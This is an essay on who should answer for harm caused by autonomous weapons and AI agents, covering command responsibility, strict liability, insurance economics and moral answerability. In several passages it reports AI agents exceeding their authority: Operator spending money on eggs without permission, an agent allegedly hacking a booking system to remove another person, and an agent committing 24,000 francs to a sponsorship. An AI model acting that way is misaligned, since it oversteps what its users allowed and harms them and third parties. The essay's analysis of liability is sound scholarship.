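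Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, thinks that shared responsibility and command responsibility are enough, and illustrates this with the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. Green told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. On a form that asked about his interests, he wrote that he had none apart from killing Iraqis. The army kept him on duty, and he and other soldiers later raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. Green's guilt does not excuse the leaders who left an evidently unfit man with a gun. By the same reasoning, officers who deploy an evidently unfit machine are to blame for what it does. That is convincing, but Green's leaders had been warned, so his case is little help in judging officers who deploy a machine that passed every reasonable test.

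Himmelreich's argument also covers the careful commander. He accepts that responsibility requires control, and asks what exactly she controls. On his definition, she controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

If a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound, she controls whether the compound is bombed. Suppose instead that she orders it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a certain convoy. In similar situations, it would have bombed something else or nothing, so she did not control the bombing of that convoy (outcome A). But she did control the more general outcome that the weapon goes out and bombs some target or none (outcome B). B occurs whenever A does, but B can also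 occur without A.

Himmelreich uses this distinction to deal with three claims that cannot all be true: the commander does not control A, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for A. He gives up the third and holds her responsible for taking a risk, not for the bombing of that convoy as such. He compares her to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer can't control which victim dies, but he is obviously responsible.

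Outcome B includes everything the weapon might do once the commander sends it, so she controls little more than whether to send it. As with Taddeo and Blanchard's gambit, she answers for a decision that may have been right. Comparing her to the killer is misleading because he is certain to kill someone and means to. In Himmelreich's other example, which is closer, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber. Everyone knows the risk, and the climber and a ranger die. The head of the team has to explain her decision and perhaps apologise to the families, but she deserves blame only if she decided recklessly or negligently.

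Himmelreich adds that any commander can foresee that a weapon will sometimes choose a wrong target, so she usually can't plead ignorance. He leaves open how improbable a harm must be before she no longer has to answer for it. His argument makes a careful commander answerable for the deaths but not blameworthy, so people who want someone to blame will still have no one.

### Whether human soldiers leave the same gap

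The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubts that machines create a special problem. In a 2023 article, he points out that wars between humans already involve many deaths for which no one is criminally responsible. A soldier who attacks a vehicle because he honestly believes it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller argues that autonomous weapons should worry us in this respect only if they make such deaths more common. He expects them to make such deaths less common, because they should identify targets more accurately than frightened, tired or angry soldiers.

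Bo replied to Heller's article in 2025 in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapons systems). Bo agrees that the existing gap is real but denies that we have to accept it. Armies may use the word "mistake" to hide failures throughout the process of choosing targets. The analyst may think the commander pressed him for an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander may think she acted on good information, so everyone can believe that someone else was responsible.

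Bo also thinks Heller's comparison is too simple, because armies mostly use AI together with people. Programmers and data labellers build their assumptions into a system, and the system shapes what officers decide. One source told reporters that Israeli personnel using the target-selection system Lavender spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. If such a strike kills the wrong person, it is hard to tell whether the human or the machine made the error. Armies also lack good statistics on human mistakes to compare the machines against.

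Both have a point. We could in principle compare how many civilians die with and without an AI system, even if we cannot say whose error caused each death. If the system greatly reduced deaths, it would be strange to reject it because more of the remaining deaths had no culprit. But the relatives of someone it killed want an answer about that death, not about averages, and the lack of an answer for other victims is a poor reason to give them none.

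When Bo wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with AI-enabled targeting. Bo expects courts to pay more attention to failures of supervision and to whether people could foresee the risks, and fears that courts might blame whoever was closest to the machine. This has happened in aviation, where people kept blaming pilots for accidents after automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

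### Making the state pay

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, would hold the state liable to victims instead of looking for a guilty officer. Her proposal borrows from tort law, the part of civil law that requires people to compensate those they harm. She first proposed "war torts" in 2016 for serious violations of the laws of war by autonomous weapons, and in 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm in general. At present, a state has to make reparation only for unlawful acts, but a lawful attack can also kill civilians unintentionally. Under war torts, the state would pay for the harm whether or not the attack was lawful.

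The victims would then not need to prove who made which error. This is a great advantage if, as Crootof argues in a passage that Bo quotes, equipment failures, bad data and misunderstandings "compound each other". No careful officer would go to prison to give the victims' families an answer. But the money would come from taxpayers, and a rich state might treat it as a cost of war. The families would also not learn from compensation whether anyone did wrong, so investigations would still be needed. States would have to agree to this, including those that fight most and so have the most to lose.

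Official policy still relies on individuals to take care. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which Spadaro cites, requires those who authorise or operate them to use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, and a 2023 revision kept this requirement. According to Filler, the United States and several allies increasingly argue that a commander need not be able to interrupt every decision a weapon makes, as long as the weapon stays within the intent and limits she set beforehand.

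A United Nations group of government experts agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible and that states should keep autonomous weapons within a responsible chain of command. They also warned against treating the weapons as people. Spadaro found that, as of 2023, there was broad agreement on the chain of command but none on how much control humans must have. That year, states asked the group to draft elements of an agreement in time for a review conference in 2026. Neither the American directive nor the 2019 principles make a careful officer liable merely because she was in command.

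### What carries over to a civilian supervisor

Article 28 covers only crimes such as genocide and war crimes, not cancelled orders for medicine, but its conditions are a reasonable guide to when a superior in a firm deserves blame. She must have had the power to prevent the harm, had some warning of it, and failed to act.

The wholesaler's supervisor has little of a commander's power. The supervisor could not have stopped the deployment and has no power over the suppliers' agents that work with the purchasing agent. Spadaro describes a similar problem with drone swarms, where the operator cannot control the swarm as a whole and can only adjust how the drones respond to one another and to their surroundings. The director of operations is much more like a commander, because she can restrict the purchasing agent or take it out of use. If responsibility goes with office, it should go to her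 office rather than the supervisor's, even though the supervisor was closer to the accident.

Spadaro's list of commanders' duties also suggests what the director should do. She should make sure the staff know how the agent tends to fail and how to stop it. She should also get reports of its mistakes and keep it away from tasks where a mistake could be disastrous. After the patient's seizure, the director knows that the agent can mistake a genuine order for a duplicate. If she lets it keep cancelling medicines unchecked and someone else is hurt, she will be at fault in the ordinary way.

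She had taken every reasonable precaution before the first seizure, so the closest military parallel is the Navy's practice of relieving captains, not the legal doctrine of command responsibility. The wholesaler could replace her to regain the clinics' trust without claiming that she deserved it.

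## The case for strict liability of whoever deploys the agent

Replacing the director would not pay the patient's medical bills. Suing the wholesaler for negligence probably wouldn't either, because the wholesaler had taken reasonable care. The patient would bear the whole cost of an accident that the wholesaler's AI agent caused while saving the wholesaler money. Strict liability would move that cost to the wholesaler, as long as the patient could show that the agent caused the injury.

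### Tigers, faulty cars and employees

The law already makes some people pay for accidents that were not their fault. Supporters of strict liability for AI usually start from the rules on dangerous animals and activities, defective products, or employees.

Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it gets out and bites a neighbour, however strong the cage was. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, compares AI to a tiger in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, a 2026 interview by Douglas. The rule for dogs is more lenient. A dog's owner is strictly liable only if she knew that this particular dog was dangerous, so in effect every dog gets one free bite. Lior argued in an earlier article, *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), that sorting AI systems into wild and domestic ones would be arbitrary. The classification would matter a lot to the patient, because if the agent counted as domestic,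 its deployer might not be strictly liable for the seizure.

Activities such as blasting can also bring strict liability, but courts generally require the activity to be both dangerous and uncommon. AI agents are no longer very uncommon. The Harvard law professor Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts should stop requiring the activity to be uncommon. This seems right, since a dangerous activity does not become safer when more people take it up. But the agent's activity would still have to count as dangerous, and ordering stock is not dangerous in the way that blasting is.

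Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects, sometimes even when nobody can find the defect. *Machines Without Principals* (Vladeck, 2014) describes lawsuits over Toyota cars that drivers said had accelerated by themselves. Engineers never identified the cause, but an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million after apparently concluding that the car was more likely to blame than the driver. Vladeck thinks existing law can deal with failures like these, which are frequent and follow a pattern.

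He is more worried about rare failures that no defect explains. Suppose a pedestrian darts in front of a driverless car. Its designers instructed it never to hit people, even if it had to steer into a wall, but it brakes gently and hits her. To win, she would probably have to show that a safer design was available, which requires expensive experts, and jurors might think the car made a sensible choice. The wholesaler's patient would have the same trouble, because the engineers found no bug. Product liability also falls on the developer, not the deployer.

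Vicarious liability for employees, or *respondeat superior*, fits the deployer better. Lior would treat an AI system as a servant and whoever directs it as the employer. One purpose of the doctrine is to protect victims when the employee has no money, and Oxford Law Blogs (2024) points out that an AI system never has any. An employer can escape liability by showing that the employee was on a "frolic", meaning on business of his own. The same post argues that nothing an AI agent does could count as a frolic, so the employer would always have to pay.

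This comparison has a gap much like the one in command responsibility. An employer pays when an employee does wrong, usually through negligence, and software cannot be negligent. If a human buyer had cancelled the clinic's order after making every reasonable check, the wholesaler would owe the patient nothing. Lior admits there is something false about calling software a servant. She uses the comparison because it leads to strict liability, so it can't also be the reason for wanting strict liability.

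### Paying without being guilty

Vladeck proposes strict liability, "completely uncoupled from notions of fault", for driverless-car accidents that no defect explains, and his reasons do not depend on a comparison. He thinks it unfair for a blameless victim to bear the loss, a moral claim that others dispute. He also points out that companies can spread the cost over all their customers by raising prices slightly. The rule would save money on lawyers and experts looking for a fault that may not exist. Its predictability would also help companies plan, which might encourage innovation.

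Strict liability saves on lawyers, and this matters most when the loss is small. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission, although OpenAI had built in safeguards against such purchases. Nobody would pay an expert to find out whether those safeguards were reasonable when so little money was lost.

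Vladeck describes his proposal as a kind of insurance that courts would impose, and says that the companies paying would not be "wrongdoers". A judgment against the wholesaler would therefore not imply that it had acted wrongly. The patient would get money but still have nobody to resent. Nobody would go to prison either, since punishing people without fault needs a separate and much stronger defence.

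However, Vladeck wants the companies that make the car to pay, not its owner. He says in a footnote that charging the owner does not seem fair, because the owner's conduct had nothing to do with the accident. He allows that compulsory insurance for owners might be simpler if accidents turn out to be very rare. The wholesaler is less passive than the owner of a driverless car, because it decided what the agent would buy and cancel, and how much of this work to give it.

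### How much work to give the agent

The economic case for making deployers pay depends on that last decision. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, starts with a firm that can take more or less care. If *x* is the amount spent on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident and *h* the harm it would do, the aim is to minimise *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected losses from accidents.

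In his example, an accident costs 100. Without care, its probability is 15%, so the total cost is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is therefore best, even though high care would prevent more accidents. A strictly liable firm chooses moderate care because it pays the whole total. Under negligence, a firm would also choose moderate care if courts require it, because spending 3 frees it from an expected liability of 15.

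Shavell (1980) pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that the two rules lead a firm to undertake different amounts of an activity. A careful driver who doubles her mileage roughly doubles the number of accidents she causes. If she hits someone, a court applying negligence will ask how she was driving, but hardly ever whether she needed to make the trip.

Suppose a firm gives its agent purchasing work in batches, starting with the most valuable. The first batch brings a benefit of $40,000, the second adds $25,000, the third $15,000 and the fourth $6,000. Taking care costs $3,000 a batch and still leaves a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, so each batch causes expected harm of $10,000.

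| Batch | Added benefit | Cost to the careful firm under negligence | Cost to the firm under strict liability | Added value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 3 | 13 | 27 |
| Second | 25 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Third | 15 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| Fourth | 6 | 3 | 13 | −7 |

Under negligence, the careful firm never pays for accidents, so it runs the fourth batch, which brings in 6 and costs the firm 3. That batch also causes other people an average of 10 in harm. Under strict liability, the firm would also pay for that harm, bringing its cost to 13, so it stops after three batches. This raises the net value to society from 34 to 41.

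A court could in theory call it negligent to run the fourth batch at all, but it would have to know what each batch was worth, and usually only the firm knows that. The problem may be worse for AI agents than for human buyers. A firm that wants more work from people has to hire them, which makes it consider whether the work is worth doing. It can give an agent another batch at very little cost, so it has less reason to consider this.

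### Firms that cannot pay

Now suppose that the firm owns only 100, too little to pay for an accident in full, and that skipping care raises the chance of the loss to 3%. Care is worthwhile for society, because it costs 3 per batch and reduces the expected harm from 30 to 10. But the firm can't lose more than the 100 it owns, so its expected payment per batch is 1 with care and 3 without. Care saves the firm only 2 and costs it 3, so the firm skips it. Each batch then costs the firm only 3, so it runs all four, which bring in 86 and cause expected harm of 120.

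Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that the firm tends to take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. He also found that strict liability reduces care more than negligence does, because a careful firm escapes liability completely under negligence. For example, if the firm owned 120, care would save it 3.6 per batch under negligence but only 2.4 under strict liability, so it would pay 3 for care only under negligence. This is a serious weakness in the case for strict liability if many deployers are small companies.

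Such a firm won't buy insurance voluntarily, because most of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay. In Shavell's example, someone who owns $30,000 might face a liability of $100,000, so seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for the $70,000 he doesn't have. Insurance will therefore solve the problem only if the law requires it.

The result then depends on whether the insurer can tell how careful the firm is. If it can, it will charge a premium of 10 for a careful batch and 30 for a careless one, and the firm will do what a rich firm does under strict liability. If it can't, it has to assume that every batch is careless and charge 30 for each. The firm then has no reason to take care, but it will run only the first batch, since none of the others is worth 30.

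| The firm owns 100 and is strictly liable | Takes care? | Batches | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | No | 4 | −34 |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer can check care | Yes | 3 | 41 |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer cannot check care | No | 1 | 10 |

Insurers could perhaps check how carefully AI agents are used by looking at their logs and spending limits. At present, though, insurers often do not know which risks they are covering. Douglas cites a report that more than 90% of their exposure to AI comes from policies that neither include nor exclude it. An insurer that has not priced the agent's work will not charge more for a fourth batch.

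The law could instead require deployers to own a minimum amount of assets, a solution Shavell (2004) examined in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*. In our example, the firm would take care only if it owned more than 150, and would give up the fourth batch only if it owned more than 300. The requirement would also keep out smaller firms whose first batch was well worth running.

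A compensation fund would pay victims without a lawsuit against the deployer. Vladeck mentions the American fund for children injured by certain vaccines, which gets its money from a tax on vaccine sales. A similar levy on agent work could pay our patient even if the wholesaler had gone bankrupt. If the levy rose with each batch, it could also discourage the fourth one. But a levy that is the same for careful and careless firms gives them no reason to be careful, and Lior objects that funds compensate people without deterring harm. Charging more to deployers with bad safety records would help, although the fund would then have to assess them much as an insurer does. A fund seems most useful as a backup for victims whose deployer is unknown or has no money.

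### Discouraged innovation and careless victims

Some people think strict liability would keep useful technology off the market. According to Lior, the legal scholars Marchant and Lindor would prefer no liability for driverless cars, because even an imperfect one would be safer than a human driver. She replies that nobody has explained why the injured person should subsidise the technology. Companies that never pay for accidents also have less reason to improve products they already sell.

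Haykel, writing for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a compromise in which companies get immunity from liability if they accept measures such as outside audits. The audits might make firms more careful, but a firm with immunity would have the same reason to run the fourth batch as a firm liable only for negligence.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025) gives a better version of the objection about innovation. Deployers often do not receive all the benefits of AI, so they may use it too little if they have to pay for all the harm. Suppose the fourth batch also lowered the price of medicine and saved clinics 10. It would then be worth 16 to society and cost 13, but a strictly liable firm would still refuse to run it.

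Herbosch proposes that society pay part of the cost, for example through subsidies, so that victims do not have to. This seems right for work such as drug research, which may help patients for generations. It is less convincing for a wholesaler's purchasing department, because a business can usually charge its customers for the benefits they receive.

Applying strict liability only to machines creates another problem. Suppose a careful human buyer would cause twice as much harm per batch as the agent. The firm would pay nothing for her accidents but 10 per batch for the agent's, so it might keep the human and cause more harm. The law could avoid this by making firms strictly liable for the same work whoever does it, but that would be a much bigger change than most supporters of strict liability for AI propose.

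Victims can sometimes prevent accidents too, and they may take less care if they know that someone else will pay. For example, a clinic might ignore a message asking it to confirm an unusual order. Herbosch would reduce or refuse compensation when the victim was careless, as courts already do in many other cases. But he stresses that people often do not know that an AI system is involved. Making those people bear the loss would not prevent any accidents. A cyclist can't take special care around a car if she doesn't know that software is steering it, and a patient can't check on an agent at a wholesaler she has never heard of.

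### Whether the developer should pay instead

Developers can often do more than deployers to make an agent reliable. Lior told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that the leading AI laboratories are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility. She would have companies that deploy the laboratories' models share responsibility when the deployers' own choices contribute to the harm.

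Herbosch goes further and concludes that deployers should not be strictly liable. Their duty of care should instead increase with what the developer has told them about the agent and its limits. In simple cases where the deployer knows everything relevant, the duty might be demanding enough to come close to strict liability. Tying the duty to disclosure would give developers a reason to explain their products properly, and would spare a deployer who had no way of knowing that the agent was unreliable.

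However, Herbosch accepts that negligence rules may do little to limit how much of an activity people undertake. The deployer has more control over that than the developer does. A developer that sells the same agent to thousands of firms may not know whether it will order epilepsy medicine or paper clips, and it doesn't decide how many batches each firm runs.

If the developer were strictly liable, it could pass the cost on to the wholesaler. An extra charge of 10 per batch would have the same effect as making the wholesaler liable. But if the developer charged a fixed monthly fee, the fourth batch would again cost the wholesaler only 3. The developer would also need to charge more for dangerous work than for safe work, so it would have to find out what each customer was doing.

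A practical solution would be to let the patient claim the full amount from either company and let the companies divide the cost by contract. Vladeck suggests something similar for driverless cars, where the companies that make the car and its parts would be jointly liable as a "common enterprise", so the victim would not have to work out whose component failed. Extending this to a business that deploys an agent would also help when the developer has disappeared, or has released its model for anyone to use and has no contract with the deployer.

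The case for strict liability is weaker when the deployer is an ordinary person. Axios reports that an Australian asked his agent to get him into a fitness class that was full, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. He could easily afford to compensate that person for a missed class. But he could not have tested the agent for six months as the wholesaler did, and he might have been ruined if it had damaged a hospital's booking system. For private users, the developer or a compulsory insurance scheme should probably bear most of the cost.

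### Judging how the human and the agent worked together

American courts may not accept strict liability for AI. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law if they consider AI socially useful. He thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing. Lior herself told Douglas that her view is "not popular right now". She expects the law to move to negligence once people have worked out the AI equivalents of seat belts and airbags. That makes sense for care, because courts will then know what to require, but it would not stop careful firms from running the fourth batch.

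In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes to decide who is liable by how the human and the agent interacted. If the human controlled the software step by step, it was an ordinary tool and the usual rules for defective products apply. If the agent took up an aim that nobody had given it, Yao compares this to an employee's frolic. The Oxford post denies that an agent can go on a frolic, but Yao uses the idea to free the user from liability and make the developer strictly liable.

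Many cases fall between these two. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't afford that and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and chooses the goal but not the methods. Clients are generally not liable for a contractor's methods, so liability might fall on whoever let the agent make such a large commitment without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given it authority to sign contracts, he would share the liability.

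To sort such cases, a court would look in the agent's log for the answers to four questions:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller steps connect that goal to the harmful one?
- Was the harmful step within the agent's permissions?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary, for example by affecting an outsider or doing something irreversible, without anyone confirming it?

In the wholesaler's case, the buyer set a goal, and cancelling duplicate orders was a natural way to pursue it. The agent also stayed within its limits. But the cancellation affected a clinic and its patient, and nobody confirmed it. Yao would therefore probably say the fault lies with whoever built or deployed an agent that could cancel medicine without asking, and that may well be right.

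But suppose the agent had asked. The supervisor would have seen two identical orders from the same clinic in one week, and might reasonably have approved the cancellation. The log would be complete and show that everyone had taken care, but the patient would still have no compensation. Yao concedes that strict liability is better for victims when the evidence about the interaction is unavailable, and that strict liability, compulsory insurance or a fund is better when the liable party can't pay. The same seems true when the evidence is perfect and nobody was at fault. A log also records only what happened in one piece of work, so a court can't use it to decide whether the firm should have run three batches instead of four.

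## Owing an answer without deserving blame

An insurer could pay all the patient's bills without anyone from the wholesaler ever getting in touch. Many people would feel that something was missing, even if they accepted that nobody at the firm had done anything wrong. Several philosophers think someone involved owes the patient an answer, meaning an explanation and perhaps an apology, whether or not anyone was at fault. They developed this idea from an example that didn't involve computers.

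### The lorry driver

The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who hits and kills a child through no fault of his own. *Moral Entanglement* (Goetze, 2021) describes the driver as sober, attentive and obeying the rules of the road when the child darts in front of him. Williams thought we would feel sorry for the driver but would still see "something special" in his relation to the accident. He called the feeling we expect of the driver "agent-regret". It combines sorrow with the wish that his own actions had not led to the death, so it differs from the sadness of someone who only reads about the accident.

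Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, tries to explain why we expect this. She compares two drivers who have both put off having their brakes checked, which makes an accident ten per cent more likely. One kills a child and the other gets home safely. Wolf thinks they deserve equal blame, because they differ only in luck. But we would be appalled if the driver who killed the child told himself that thousands of people are just as careless and thought no more about it. We would also worry about the lucky driver if he had nightmares about a child he never hit.

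Wolf's explanation is that we admire a virtue that has no name, a readiness to take responsibility for more than an impartial observer would assign to us. Someone with this virtue offers to pay for a vase she broke even if it is unclear whether she was at fault. If a bystander offered to pay, we would find it generous but slightly puzzling. Wolf calls this readiness a virtue because it is a form of generosity and because it shows that we accept our place in a world where we affect one another by accident as well as on purpose. She does not think taking more responsibility is always better, and says the driver's friends should comfort him by pointing out how much was bad luck.

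Wolf's drivers were slightly negligent, unlike Williams's driver. She extends her conclusion to people who did nothing wrong, for whom she thinks agent-regret may be appropriate but guilt is not. But our shock at a man who skipped a brake check and then shrugged off a death is weaker evidence about a man whose brakes were perfect. A virtue also gives the victim no right to anything. The patient could be grateful for the director of operations' generosity but could hardly demand it.

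In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, the philosopher David Enoch (2011) treats the virtue as a duty. He argues that the driver is not responsible for the death but has a duty to make himself responsible, which he can do by an act of will. People can do this only for things in the "penumbra" of their agency, which are close to what they do but not fully theirs, such as the unforeseen results of their actions and the behaviour of their young children or their country. Nobody alive today can take responsibility for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves. People are already responsible for their own deliberate acts, so they don't need to take responsibility for them.

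On this account, bad luck gives the driver a new duty without making him any guiltier. Luck often gives people duties in other cases too. Someone who happens to be walking past a pond when a child falls in has a duty to help that he would not have had if he had taken another path.

### Making oneself answerable by declaring it

In 2022, Kiener applied a similar idea to AI, arguing that a declaration can make a faultless person answerable, though not blameworthy. Besides explaining and apologising, she might have to ask how the victims are recovering and prevent the same thing from happening again. The director could make herself answerable before the purchasing agent launched or a week after the seizure, even if she had previously owed nobody an answer.

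Kiener argues mainly by comparing this with promising. According to the philosopher David Owens, people have an interest in controlling what others are obliged to do. If a friend promises to help you move house, you can hold her to it or let her off, and having that choice is good for you, apart from the help itself. Your friend also has an interest in being able to give you that choice. Owens thinks the power to promise exists because it serves these interests.

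Kiener thinks someone harmed by an AI system has a comparable interest. The patient wants an explanation and wants someone to owe it. If the director owes it, she has to treat the seizure as something that happened to a person, not as bad weather or a damaged parcel for an insurer to deal with. The patient can also decide whether to insist on the explanation, and so has some say in what happens next. If nobody is already answerable, only a power to make oneself answerable can satisfy this interest. The power also benefits those involved in the harm, because it lets them do something for the victim.

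His other argument comes from contractualism, the theory that correct moral principles are those no one could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. The philosopher Gary Watson argued that no one could reasonably reject a principle that lets people bind themselves by promising. Kiener thinks the same is true of a principle that lets people make themselves answerable, if it does not expose them to blame and covers only people with a real connection to the harm.

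These arguments show that the power would be useful, but an ordinary promise could provide many of the same benefits. The director could promise the patient an explanation, a visit every month and new checks on cancelled orders. But a promise cannot provide a proper apology, because Kiener holds that people can apologise only for things they are responsible for. His proposal therefore adds something only if declaring herself responsible makes the director responsible enough to apologise, and not just to express regret. Kiener acknowledged in a later article, *AI and Responsibility* (2024), that the strongest objection to such views is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing.

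Only people who took part in developing or using the system can make themselves answerable for it. A stranger who claimed responsibility could not explain what happened, and might insult the victim or distract attention from those who should come forward. Among participants, Kiener thinks a declaration of responsibility is worth most from those who were close to the harm and whose contribution mattered. These may be different people. The buyer who typed the request was closer to the cancellation than the developer's engineers, but the engineers may have had more influence on it.

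Kiener thinks that coming forward can be a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else can meaningfully do so. He quotes Adam Smith, who called it "the highest brutality" to offer no apology or atonement. But he concedes that nobody is guaranteed to come forward, so the responsibility gap may narrow only slightly. One likely reason, which Nyholm (2025) points out, is that people have different incentives for praise and blame. A firm that readily takes credit for the money its agent saves may say little after an accident.

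The wrong people may also volunteer. Mason (2023), in *Pitfalls of Being in the World*, warns that preconceptions about gender, race and class distort who tends to take responsibility. At the wholesaler, a junior supervisor who is used to apologising might write to the patient while the director says nothing. Kiener suggests making answerability a condition of certain jobs, which would deal with both problems if firms chose the right jobs. This condition is much milder than the one Champagne and Tonkens attach to high office, because the director would owe an explanation instead of facing punishment.

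### Being answerable already

In his 2024 article, Kiener argues that many people owe an answer without declaring anything. A person is answerable for a harm if

- she caused it or contributed to causing it, and
- she had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability" because it does not require fault. The lorry driver meets both conditions, since he hit the child and all drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people. The child's parents may therefore demand an answer from him. The answer can be short, perhaps only that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident. Even if the parents already know this, Kiener thinks they are entitled to hear it from him.

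Many philosophers would disagree, because they think people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. David Shoemaker, for example, asks whether the person stands by her reasons for what she did or can look back and see something to change. The lorry driver does not approve of hitting children and has no reason to drive differently in future, so Shoemaker concludes that he is not answerable for the death.

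Kiener supports his view with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not "evaporate" when someone fails to do what it requires, even if the failure was justified. A father who cannot take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, make it up to them some other way, or at least apologise. His original reason is now a reason to do the next best thing. For the lorry driver, Kiener argues, the next best thing to not hitting the child is to answer to the parents. If he told them that the death had nothing to do with him, he would add disrespect to the harm he had already done.

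The lorry driver did everything his duty required, so it is not obvious what he failed to do. Kiener replies that the driver's precautions still did not achieve their aim. That is true, but it suggests that the reason that persists is the simple one everyone has not to kill a child, rather than a driver's special duty to take precautions. The special duty may still help to exclude people with a trivial connection to the harm. Suppose the driver's sister rang him before he set off, and without the delay he would not have hit the child. She contributed to the death, but phoning her brother did not give her a duty to guard against road accidents.

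Kiener thinks strict answerability best explains what we expect from the lorry driver, so we have to compare it with other explanations. He does not claim that his argument is conclusive. Wolf and Enoch also condemn a driver who is indifferent to the death. One advantage of Kiener's explanation is that the parents can demand an answer, which they could not do if the driver merely lacked a virtue. Another is that the driver does not have to create responsibility by an act of will. But someone who shares Shoemaker's view can accept that the driver should be kind to the parents and deny that this has anything to do with responsibility.

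### Too many people to ask

An AI system usually involves many people, and Kiener thinks most of them meet his two conditions. Engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers, users and executives all have a duty to guard against the harm the system might do, and their work combines to produce that harm. He concludes that AI creates an "abundance" of responsibility, not a gap.

He illustrates this with Carol, a developer, and Dan, who owns a self-driving car. Carol's software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so Carol and Dan both contributed to it and must answer for it.

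Kiener reaches the same verdict when Carol's software and Dan's settings would each have been enough to cause a crash. Both are then fully responsible, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. The verdict changes if Carol built only a backup system, which would have failed if Dan's settings had not already made the car speed up. Only Dan then has to answer, because Carol's system did nothing.

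The wholesaler's director and its buyer would owe the patient an answer, as would the developer's engineers and probably the people who deployed the suppliers' agents. Kiener (2023) also counts collectives, so the wholesaler itself could owe one. Even the clinic might, because it placed two identical orders in a week and has a duty to make sure its patients get their medicine. The supervisor's position is less clear. She read every alert but received none about this order, so at most she failed to stop the cancellation, and Kiener leaves aside how omissions cause harm.

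Many people owe victims an answer, but Kiener thinks it would be impractical to hold them all answerable, and arbitrary and unjust to pick out only a few. Victims therefore have no fair way of getting an answer.

The dilemma seems less serious than he suggests. By his own account, people either owe an answer or do not, but a larger contribution can make the duty more pressing and give the victim a reason to approach that person first, so the order need not be arbitrary. Contributions are hard to measure, though. Kiener notes that people whose acts were each enough to cause a crash contributed more than people whose acts had to combine, if causing something means transferring energy to it. They contributed less if it means making a difference to whether the crash happens, because it would still have happened if one of them had not acted.

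The patient could avoid this problem by starting with whoever knows most about why the firm used the agent and has the power to change how it works, usually the director. Sending one person to prison for what thirty people did would be unfair, but asking one of them for an explanation hardly is. It would be worse if all thirty wrote to the patient to say they did their best, and none explained how their work fitted together.

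### Goetze's moral entanglement

Goetze reaches a similar conclusion from a family example. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, even if they did nothing wrong. Goetze calls this "moral entanglement". People are entangled with someone or something when its behaviour is closely connected to their agency or to an important part of who they are, such as being a parent. What they should do depends on how strong the connection is.

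| Strength of the connection | What the person should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | Accept that he is at fault | A father told his daughter to commit a robbery |
| Fairly strong | Apologise and help, which he is already obliged to do | The daughter committed the robbery on her own initiative |
| Weaker | Take on new duties to help put things right | A citizen who ignores politics learns that her country has started an unjust war |
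| Very weak | Perhaps nothing | An emigrant has few remaining ties to that country |

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) applies this to people who build autonomous systems. They choose the training data, set the system's goals and decide when it has learned enough, so their intentions remain entangled with what it does later. Their profession also puts them in the best position to foresee and correct its mistakes. If an autonomous drone kills a child, its builders may not be to blame, but they must take responsibility. They might apologise, explain what happened, compensate the family where possible, and change the system or give up their military contracts. The officers and politicians who authorised the drone are also entangled with what it does, and by the same reasoning a deployer such as the wholesaler would be entangled with what its system does.

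Goetze says entanglement arises where it is uncertain how far a person's agency extends. But the engineers who went through the wholesaler's records know exactly what everyone did. If the duty to answer depended on uncertainty, good records would remove it, which can't be right. The appeal to identity is also awkward, because it implies that a programmer who cares only about her salary is less entangled with the agent than a colleague who loves the work, and so owes the patient less.

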